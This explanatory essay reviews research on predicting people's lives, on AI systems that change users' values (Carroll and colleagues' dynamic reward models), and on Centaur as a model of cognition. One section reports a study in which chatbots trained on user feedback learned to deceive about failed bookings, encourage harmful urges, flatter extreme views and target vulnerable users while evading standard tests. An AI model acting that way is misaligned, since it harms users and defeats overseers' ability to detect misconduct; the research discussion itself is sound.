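Life2vec scored 0.41 on that question for people aged 55 or younger, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Savcisens and colleagues report that this was 11% higher than the other methods they tried, including insurers' life tables and simpler neural networks.

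This is a real improvement, but it does not show that better methods would have produced good predictions in the Challenge. Serious illness often generates hospital records before it kills someone, and life2vec did better for people who had more of these records. The researchers examined five people who had died despite a low predicted risk: two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. There may be no comparable records for predicting school grades. Life2vec also predicted people's answers to four questions about how outgoing they were, but it was significantly better than a simpler neural network on only two of them.

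### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell and colleagues used the American study's data up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. The outcomes covered health, money, school and friendships, and the researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each one. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the predictions were no better than predicting the average for everyone.

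Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, which is how much better a complex model predicts than a very simple one. The idea comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster who is right on most days may have little skill if "the same weather as today" would have been right nearly as often. Here the formula is:

skill = R-squared of the best complex model − R-squared of a very simple model

The simple model used one variable, which a program picked. The median skill was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. For nearly a third of all outcomes, the simple model did better than the complex one.

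Physical traits were the easiest to predict. For a teenager's height, the complex model reached an R-squared of 0.62, a skill of 0.29 over a simple model that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height relative to other children at age 9, this two-variable model also reached 0.62. Apparently, almost all of the complex model's advantage came from the fact that tall children tend to become tall teenagers.

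A few social outcomes were also fairly predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the household's income (0.53). The median R-squared was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only the parents and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. The models predicted the household's circumstances better than how the child would turn out, which limits their use for anticipating a child's needs.

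These figures come from about 2,100 families, because Cantrell and colleagues are keeping the other half of the data for a final check. They used standard methods and left out newer ones, including language models. Their results were similar to those of the Challenge's winners where they could compare the two.

### Predicting the next event

A language model already contains a lot of information about how lives usually go, so it may need fewer examples. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LifeSentence* with data on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. They wrote each person's life as a list of events, using 20 event types such as starting a job, marrying or receiving a diagnosis, and fine-tuned a language model to continue the list.

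LifeSentence predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time. The next best method, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 58.2%. The difference was larger, 35.3% against 15.0%, when a model also had to predict the person's exact age at the event. Liu and colleagues call this a threefold improvement, but 35.3% is about 2.4 times 15.0%.

Part of that advantage may come from how the models predict age. The other models were built to minimise squared error, which pulls their predictions towards the average. If half the people with a certain history marry at 24 and half at 30, such a model does best by predicting 27, although none of them marry at that age. A language model can predict 24 and be exactly right half the time. But LifeSentence was also closer on average, with an error of 1.15 years when it had the type of event right, compared with 1.78 for XGBoost.

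### Why the results are compatible

LifeSentence only had to predict the next event, while Cantrell and colleagues tried to predict outcomes six years later, with many other events in between. Some events also follow almost automatically from earlier ones, but nothing comparable determines whether a nine-year-old will be anxious at 15. People who start military service nearly always finish it, for example. Liu and colleagues also added a retirement at 67 for anyone whose records did not show an earlier one, so a model could improve its score by learning that rule.

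An accuracy of 61.6% also can't be compared directly with an R-squared of 0.03, because the two scores have different baselines. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 52.9% accuracy on the same task, so LifeSentence's prediction of the type of event was a modest success compared with simpler methods. It also had far more people to learn from.

Predictions over longer periods were less precise. Liu and colleagues asked LifeSentence to write out the rest of each recorded life, an average of 23 years. Of the types of event that appeared in either the real life or the predicted one, about 63% appeared in both. This measure ignores how often and when events happened, and some overlap is expected because most adults work and have relationships. When the researchers named a type of event and asked when it would next happen, the model was wrong by 4.2 years on average.

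None of these studies varied only the length of the forecast, so they do not show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts get longer. Cantrell and colleagues expect it to fall but say the rate needs more research.

All of them predict what happens to people, which may have little to do with what people want. LifeSentence's records of a job ending include details such as the occupation and the year, but not whether the worker resigned to train as a nurse or lost her job when the factory closed. The model also reproduces German women's tendency to move to part-time work after having a child, but it could do this equally well whether they wanted shorter hours or could not find childcare. The survey's yearly life satisfaction ratings help a little, since they are evidence of how well someone thinks her life is going, but they do not show what she is aiming for.

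Low scores do not show that goals are unpredictable either. At age 9, a girl may want to finish school. She may still want to at 15 but fail her exams because she has been ill. A model could predict her goal correctly and still get her grades wrong.

### Why lives are hard to predict

Lundberg and colleagues looked for explanations by interviewing 40 families from the American study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the Challenge's best algorithm had predicted. The lead interviewers did not know the children's predicted or actual grades.

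They divide the error in a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = spread of outcomes among people with identical data + (prediction − true average for those people)²

They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. In an invented example, four children have exactly the same data and later get average grades of 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4. An algorithm has to make the same prediction for all four, and the best prediction is the mean of their grades, 3. Its mean squared error is then 0.625, all of it irreducible. If it predicts 2.8 instead, the error rises to 0.665, and the extra 0.04 is learning error.

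The interviews suggested several reasons why children who look the same in the data turn out differently. Some events happen after the data are collected. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the age-9 survey, and she later dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked at the dining table, where his parents could watch him. In the term the researchers happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75, but the algorithm had predicted 3.15.

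In other cases, the information existed but the survey had not collected it. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and Lola got into a better school through her grandparents' address. Her grades averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. A survey question can also cover the right topic too crudely. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Hennessey's grades averaged 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

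More detailed questions would help with cases like Lola's and Hennessey's, but they make learning harder. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a fairly simple model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate. The teams in the Challenge had data on 2,121 families. Data on more families would reduce learning error, but would not have made it possible to predict the death of Bella's father.

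The interviews show how such errors can arise, but not how often. A child's grades are easy to explain afterwards, and other children may have lost a parent and done well at school. But "irreducible" here means only that nobody could reduce the error with the same data. Charles's mother had newer information, and when she realised what he was doing, she banned him from the basement and his grades recovered.

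### What asking adds to watching

A Dutch competition tested how asking people about their plans affects predictions about their lives. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. One part of the competition used government registers, with training data on about 4 million people. The other used a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people in its training data, but the survey asked whether and when they intended to have a child.

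The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of actual new parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted new parents who did have a child. A perfect score is 1.

| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Registers: a few demographic facts | 0.19 |
| Registers: best model | 0.59 |
| Survey: a few demographic facts | 0.25 |
| Survey: stated intentions only | 0.64 |
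| Survey: best model | 0.76 |

The gap between 0.59 and 0.76 exaggerates the survey's advantage, because new parents were more common in the survey sample and this raises F1. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the training data for this, the survey's best score fell to 0.68, and when they also adjusted the test group, it fell to 0.63. That is too close to 0.59 to establish that the survey has an advantage, but when they compared the two best models on the same people, the survey model's errors were smaller.

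Much of the survey's predictive power came from people's stated intentions. Most of the models that researchers submitted did worse than a formula that used only those intentions. When Sivak and colleagues removed the intentions from two strong models, their scores dropped substantially, even though the survey also covered health, personality, values and relationships.

The registers do not record people's intentions, and more elaborate methods did not make up for this. A model of the same kind as life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly below a method based on decision trees. The language model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might do better, but strict rules on access to the registers make this hard to test. Data on more people would probably not help much, since the best register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people.

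Chance explains some of the remaining error. The researchers simulated couples who always acted on their intentions and left only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's intentions, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Real people also separate, fall ill and change their minds, so the true limit may be lower.

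Survey questions may have predicted better here than they did for the money games in Park and colleagues' study because the Dutch survey asked directly about what the researchers wanted to predict. Register data still helped. When Sivak and colleagues also gave the best survey model the register model's predictions, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom they had both survey and register data.

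Asking people also reveals differences that a perfect forecast of births would miss. Two women may both have no child by the end of 2023, one because she never wanted any and the other despite trying to conceive for three years. The birth register doesn't distinguish between them, though only the second might want an appointment at a fertility clinic.

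## Whose values count when a person changes?

People who told the Dutch survey that they wanted a child could change their minds a year later, and a model fitted to their first answers would be out of date. Researchers can ask again, but that helps less when the system using the model caused the change. Suppose a streaming service learns in January that a listener slightly prefers folk music, plays her little else, and finds in June that she has lost interest in everything but folk. A model fitted in June would predict her choices very well, but the service would have helped create the taste it was measuring. On these grounds, Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that people's choices are not always independent evidence of what benefits them.

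It may also be unclear which of a person's views a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order her fast food. In a second version, the designers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up content, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

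### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which combines a list of situations, actions and their likely results with a reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers anything that affects how she would judge an action, including her beliefs and moods. In their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, an action can change θ as well as the situation:

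P(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can also score actions taken while the person is in another state. For example, a sober person can disapprove of what she will want when she is drunk.

A policy is best for a given θ if it gives the highest expected total of R_θ. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best for every θ that the person could reach. The system then cannot fully satisfy all of her possible judgements, so someone has to decide which of them count.

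### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original state of mind if the system stops. The pay-offs at each step are:

| Bob's state of mind | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

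Bob originally judges that the best policy is never to show him conspiracy material, even if he comes to believe it, but as a conspiracy theorist he judges that the best policy is always to show it. No policy is best by both judgements, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob feels them at the time. The first push gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, while doing nothing gives 10 at every step. Over two steps, pushing totals −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, pushing totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. The system therefore pushes whenever its horizon, the number of steps it counts, is longer than two. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind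 at that moment.

They also prove a more general result for simple processes in which a person has two states of mind and can't return to the first after reaching the second. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change, a system that adds up rewards in this way will cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough.

It is hard to check whether 100 points mean the same to Bob in both states of mind. Unless they do, the numbers don't show that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist, even if they are right. Bob could have rated the first push at −1,000,000 to protect himself, but his later self could raise his own ratings in turn.

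Another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. In one state of mind, a person gets 5 if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it interferes. Interfering puts her in a second state of mind, in which she gets 25 if it leaves her alone and 20 if it interferes. She prefers to be left alone in both. Yet over two steps, interfering once and then stopping earns 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone throughout earns 5 + 5 = 10.

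### Holding people to their first wishes

An obvious alternative is to score everything by Bob's initial wishes. If he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist when engineers fit the model, the system never shows him the material. But if he already is one, it keeps showing him the material, and if he later loses interest by chance, it pushes him back, because his new wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the model every few months might not help, since Bob would probably repeat the same wishes each time. Inverse reinforcement learning carries a similar risk if a system infers someone's rewards once and then acts on them for years.

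Acting on a person's original wishes can also change those wishes. In a case that the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new judgement.

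### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table shows what an agent given each one would do over several steps if Bob starts in his original state of mind and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Pushes | Leaves alone |
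| Final reward | The person's at the end | Pushes | Pushes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves alone | Pushes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves alone | Pushes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves alone | Pushes |
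| Privileged reward | One that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives the system an even stronger incentive to change them than real-time reward does. A single push is enough to make Bob approve of having been pushed. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate an answer after reading it, so flattering or misleading them can raise the score.

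The natural shifts reward avoids locking people in, because it allows changes that would have happened anyway. It still fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. It also doesn't let an assistant help anyone develop better judgement than she would have reached alone. The constrained version doesn't either, since it rules out any change in how a person's judgement develops. A therapy chatbot would be of little use if it could never change how its users see things.

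Myopic reward, which counts only immediate results, stops a system from planning to influence people over a long period, but some kinds of influence raise reward immediately. In one example, clickbait brings more reward than ordinary news at the first step and then leaves users disillusioned. A longer horizon takes that disillusionment into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But it also lets a system discover slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. Even a system that chooses one step at a time may not stay short-sighted. If it picks whichever video it expects to lead to the most viewing over a whole session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up close to a system that plans for the whole session.

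Privileged reward works if the designer selects the right judgement, such as Bob's original one, but it doesn't help the designer identify that judgement. ParetoUD avoids selecting one. It allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every judgement the person could come to. Of these, it rules out any policy if another is better by one of those judgements and at least as good by all the rest. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the system is allowed to encourage either career. Such agreement is rare in the paper's examples, and without it the system may be unable to act.

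Combining the pay-offs differently would not remove the difficulty. Suppose an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she thinks the trainer should always nudge her. Her pay-offs are the same as Bob's, so an objective that uses only those numbers gives the same answer for both. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to nudge Diana. Knowing what Bob and Diana want in every state of mind therefore does not determine what the system should do. This problem is separate from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour does not determine what someone wants.

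An informed-preference theorist could say the two cases differ because Bob's new wishes rest on false beliefs, and could have the system follow his informed preferences instead. Carroll and colleagues consider something similar, but think it would be very hard to separate beliefs from preferences in practice. This approach also wouldn't help Derek, who could know that poetry will make him unhappy and still want to be a poet.

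### Parfit and Paul on changing selves

Philosophers disagreed about such cases long before AI systems could cause them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed two theories that bear on Derek's choice. According to the present-aim theory, a person should act on the aims he has now, so Derek should write poetry. According to the self-interest theory, he should do whatever will be best for him in the long run, but the theory doesn't settle whether happiness or achieving his ambition would be better for him. Parfit also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, because people always judge at some particular time.

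L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that change what a person cares about and that she cannot fully imagine beforehand. Having a first child could be one. Paul argues that people have no rational basis for choosing such changes to the self. A woman might learn from a good predictive model that people like her are usually glad to have become parents. This would make up for some of what she cannot imagine, but she would still have to decide whether the judgement of the mother she might become should outweigh her present one.

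Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reply, which is to take a weighted average of what a person's different selves value. With Bob's pay-offs, a system that did this would leave him alone only if it gave his original judgement more than about 65% of the weight. The proposal does not set that weight, and Carroll and colleagues worry that a person who chose new weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

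Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest testing nudges by whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Bob's conversion would pass this test. Pettigrew therefore requires people to approve both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends this idea to whole policies. Bob's and Diana's changes both fail the stricter test because neither of them approves beforehand.

### Chatbots trained to please their users

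These examples show what a system has reason to do. Whether training actually produces such behaviour is a separate question, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested it on language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 different openings in four kinds of conversation:

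- Users told a therapy chatbot about a strong urge, for example to take drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to put users off the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to do it.
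- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

Only the third case closely resembles Bob's. The chatbot changed what users did, which changed how they rated it later. But the researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it, and they admit this is unrealistic. In the other cases, the chatbot mostly exploited urges and opinions that users already had, or facts they could not see. That is a good reason to distrust approval as a measure of what benefits people, but weaker evidence that a chatbot can change what they value.

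Average results could easily hide such behaviour. In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but still gave the others suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the training data, but this did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

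The experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in people's values, because its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not show this. They also did not test the models on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people, but that study was about whether answers were correct, not what people valued. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether recommender systems in use had learned to influence people in harmful ways over the long term.

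### Acceptable conduct without an optimum

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of the best policy will work for people whose values change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose judgement should count. For example, teachers change what their pupils care about, and few parents object. The paper compares the problem to voting. Countries hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property.

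The comparison with human helpers supports a modest version of this conclusion. A designer can rule out some conduct without first settling what is best, because it is unacceptable on almost any view. One example is interfering with someone who would object in every state of mind. But a teacher is one influence among many, and parents and colleagues can see much of what she does. An AI assistant may talk to millions of people in private, and its developers may profit when users come to want more of what it offers. Conduct that people accept from a teacher may therefore be unacceptable from an assistant.

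We also need someone the system has not influenced to judge which changes are "acceptable". If a company surveyed its users after a year, a converted Bob would say he was delighted. The company could instead ask users in advance which kinds of change they would welcome, or ask people who had never used the system. Neither group would always be right, because users can't foresee everything they might later be glad to have learned, and outsiders may dislike a change only because they have not been through it.

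Asking in advance might help with some ordinary cases. When Alice first asks the assistant to refuse her fast food, it could ask her what should count as a genuine change of mind. She might say that a conversation with her doctor would count, but a bad day at work or the assistant's reassurance would not. The assistant would then have a standard that it had not shaped, at least for the situations she had thought of. It would still have to decide whether to hold her to that standard if she later rejects it, which is partly a question about paternalism.

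## Is accurate prediction the same as understanding?

A streaming service that refits its model every month could predict its listeners' choices very well without recording why their tastes changed. Whether such a model understands the listeners depends on what understanding is. Cognitive scientists have debated this question since 2025 in the case of Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments, often better than theories that specialists designed for those experiments. Several critics argue that Centaur does not explain any of the behaviour it predicts.

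### What Centaur can predict

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model to predict the choices people made in experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to modify, and trained it on plain-text versions of 160 experiments. These texts include every choice each participant made, a total of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks such as picking between slot machines and memorising lists.

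They scored each prediction with a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made)

A model that gave the person's choice a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 10% gets 2.30. For people whose data the researchers had held back, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the person's choice a probability of about 64%. The average was 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 (about 57%) for specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because it could pick up a participant's habits from their earlier choices, while each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody.

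Centaur also worked on some experiments that were not in its training data. It had been trained on a game in which players travel by spaceship to look for treasure, and it still predicted their choices when the spaceships were replaced with flying carpets (0.51, against 0.61 for a specialised model). It did better than Llama on logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. In another test, it predicted people's moves in simple games with 64% accuracy, but computer-generated moves with only 35%. Volunteers in the original study had also struggled with the computer's moves.

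Binz and colleagues call Centaur a domain-general model of cognition and say the next step is to translate it into a unified theory. Binz agreed in an interview with The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

Centaur is less reliable when it has to make a series of choices by itself. Binz and colleagues found that, in a task with two slot machines, it explored much as people do and won about as many points. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that it struggled to reproduce typical human behaviour in the same task. In another task, where the better option changed without warning, Centaur never adapted in some runs. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found in their own tests that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery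 Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

### Behaviour without a mechanism

More data might fix these failures, but Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make an objection in *Not Even Wrong* that would still apply. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule out some behaviour. Every serious theory, for example, rules out people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's design doesn't rule this out, so if researchers trained it on invented data showing this pattern, it would learn to predict it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

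A defender could point out that Centaur predicted the computer-generated moves badly. This shows that the trained model does not predict every pattern equally well, but Orr and colleagues are talking about the method. Centaur would probably have predicted the computer's moves well if the researchers had trained it on them.

In a second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), the same group denies that Centaur is general at all. They imagine a demon that can completely describe any task, including the procedure someone uses to carry it out. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's experiments and finds the two descriptions identical every time, because Centaur always reads the beginning of a story about a person in an experiment and predicts how it continues.

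This argument depends on how much detail the demon includes. A woman who sits through 160 computer experiments also does one thing throughout, looking at a screen and pressing keys. But Orr and colleagues would say she uses different mental procedures to remember a list and to judge a bet. Centaur may also process the two experiments differently, and a description that stops at "predict the next word" would leave out any such difference.

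*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) distinguishes between functional and structural models. A functional model produces the same results as the thing it imitates, and a structural model also works in a similar way. An aeroplane flies, for example, but its engines don't explain how a bird flies. The paper uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like results. It treats the distinction between the two kinds of model as one of degree, since a perfectly structural model of a cat would be another cat.

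To measure where Centaur falls, they list the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people who play the spaceship game. Players adjust their estimates after each reward, plan using what they know about where each spaceship tends to go, and hold a few items in a limited memory. The score is:

functional/structural ratio = (1 − S) ÷ (S + 0.01)

S is the weighted share of these mechanisms that the model has. Da Pelo and colleagues credit Centaur only with keeping earlier events available, which has a weight of 1/6. The ratio is about 4.7, and a ratio above 1 counts as mainly functional.

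The score is only as good as the theory that supplies the list. It also depends on the judgement that Centaur has no explicit representation of where the spaceships go. Centaur's billions of learned numbers could still contain one, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five other language models information about how the game works, without training them on the experiments. These models predicted 300 human choices about as well as Centaur had, although the researchers estimated the probabilities differently and call the comparison rough. The result weakens the claim that fine-tuning made Centaur especially human-like. It doesn't rule out human-like mechanisms in Centaur, because the other models also learned from human writing and might share them.

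### Tests that changed the instructions

Centaur might not even be using the information that participants used. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised the possibility that it mostly continues patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best, by changing its input in three ways:

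- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur did not obey, and its predictions of people's real choices again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still won on two of the four tasks.

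Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of their three conditions, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

The second condition is also hard to interpret. Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to follow orders. If a participant has already pressed other keys many times, a good predictor should expect her to keep ignoring an order to press J. The third condition is more damaging because the model had only a list of key presses, which doesn't show what the choices were about. The result may partly reflect flaws in the specialised models, which could be missing simple habits such as repeating the last choice. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*,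 that the tests don't refute the broader programme but do enough "to shift the burden of proof".

Four tasks are a small sample. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained when they removed information:

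| Information in the text | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the bare options, and details of what people saw and won replaced with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the options and earlier choices | −0.26 |

This supports Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little, but suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that a model can often work out the task from what happens in each round. Without those details, the models scored below 0, the score expected from random guessing. This suggests that the unfamiliar text misled them, in addition to leaving out information they needed.

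The models' predictions also depended on order only where order mattered. When people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, each question was independent of the last, and shuffling the earlier questions hardly changed the predictions. Shuffling did change them when each offer of money depended on the participant's previous answer.

Model size made little difference to how well models predicted new participants in the training experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could match a 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur. On 18 experiments outside the training data, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Learning to predict people in 160 experiments may therefore add less to a model's understanding of people in general than Centaur's results suggest.

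Some evidence suggests that Centaur does not rely on a simple shortcut. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine studies of how programmers read computer code, which is far from anything in its training. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's were. They also improved more with information about the task and depended less on earlier answers, whereas a simple shortcut would produce the opposite pattern.

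### Using a predictor to find an explanation

Centaur's defenders can accept that it is not a theory and still argue that it helps people find one. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment in which participants had to choose the better of two products. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was.

1. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices. It suggested that they pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
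2. The researchers turned this into a formula. Its error score was 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5. (The score penalises formulas for extra parameters, and lower is better.)
3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7.

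The new formula predicts as well as Centaur and is short enough for a person to read. In a follow-up, *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz and three colleagues had a language model do the revising. After five rounds, its formulas averaged 80.7, and the best reached 71.7.

In this procedure, Centaur shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the formula explains that behaviour. Oh and Gobet give their own models the same role as Centaur. They say the models estimate how well any theory could predict behaviour in a familiar experiment, but explain nothing about how people choose. However, the method doesn't show what people value. The formula describes how people combine experts' opinions, but it would be the same whether those people cared about quality or just wanted to finish the experiment.

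### What philosophers mean by understanding

Someone can know that a claim is true without understanding why. Suppose a reliable friend tells Nadia that a nurse was wrong to read a patient's diary. Nadia now knows that reading it was wrong. If she understands why, she can also explain that it invaded the patient's privacy. She can see that the diary's colour makes no difference, but that the reading would have been fine if the patient had asked the nurse to read the diary aloud. She can also see that if the nurse suspected the patient was planning suicide, Nadia would have to weigh privacy against the patient's safety.

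The philosopher Alison Hills sets out an influential account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). On her view, a person who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons from the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Nadia could learn a reason from her friend and repeat it without having all these abilities. Hills thinks that moral understanding matters partly because it helps people do the right thing for the right reasons.

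These abilities all produce something that other people can observe, so examiners can test them from outside, although each test leaves something open:

| Requirement | A possible test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping why | Change one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes only when it should | Whether the detail serves as a reason or only as a cue |
| Handling new cases | Write cases that cannot be in the training data | How different a case must be to count as new |
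| Giving reasons | Remove the reason given and ask for a new verdict | Whether that reason produced the first verdict |
| Weighing reasons | Make one consideration gradually stronger | Where the verdict ought to change |

No such test can show whether anything feels obvious or troubling to the system, or whether it cares about the patient. Some philosophers would say that understanding requires one or the other. Hills's list of abilities does not obviously require either, although acting for the right reasons plausibly involves caring about those reasons.

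Centaur has passed some tests on new cases. It has hardly been tested in other ways, because it was trained only to predict choices, not to explain them. To understand a person's values, a model would need to predict what she would want if her beliefs changed (the problem of value generalization) and identify why she would want it. Even this would differ from moral understanding, because a model could understand exactly why the people of a town value family honour without judging whether they are right to do so.

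### Right verdicts and right reasons in language models

Language models can at least give reasons for their answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the morally relevant considerations). They warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning it has read, and recommend tests designed to detect this.

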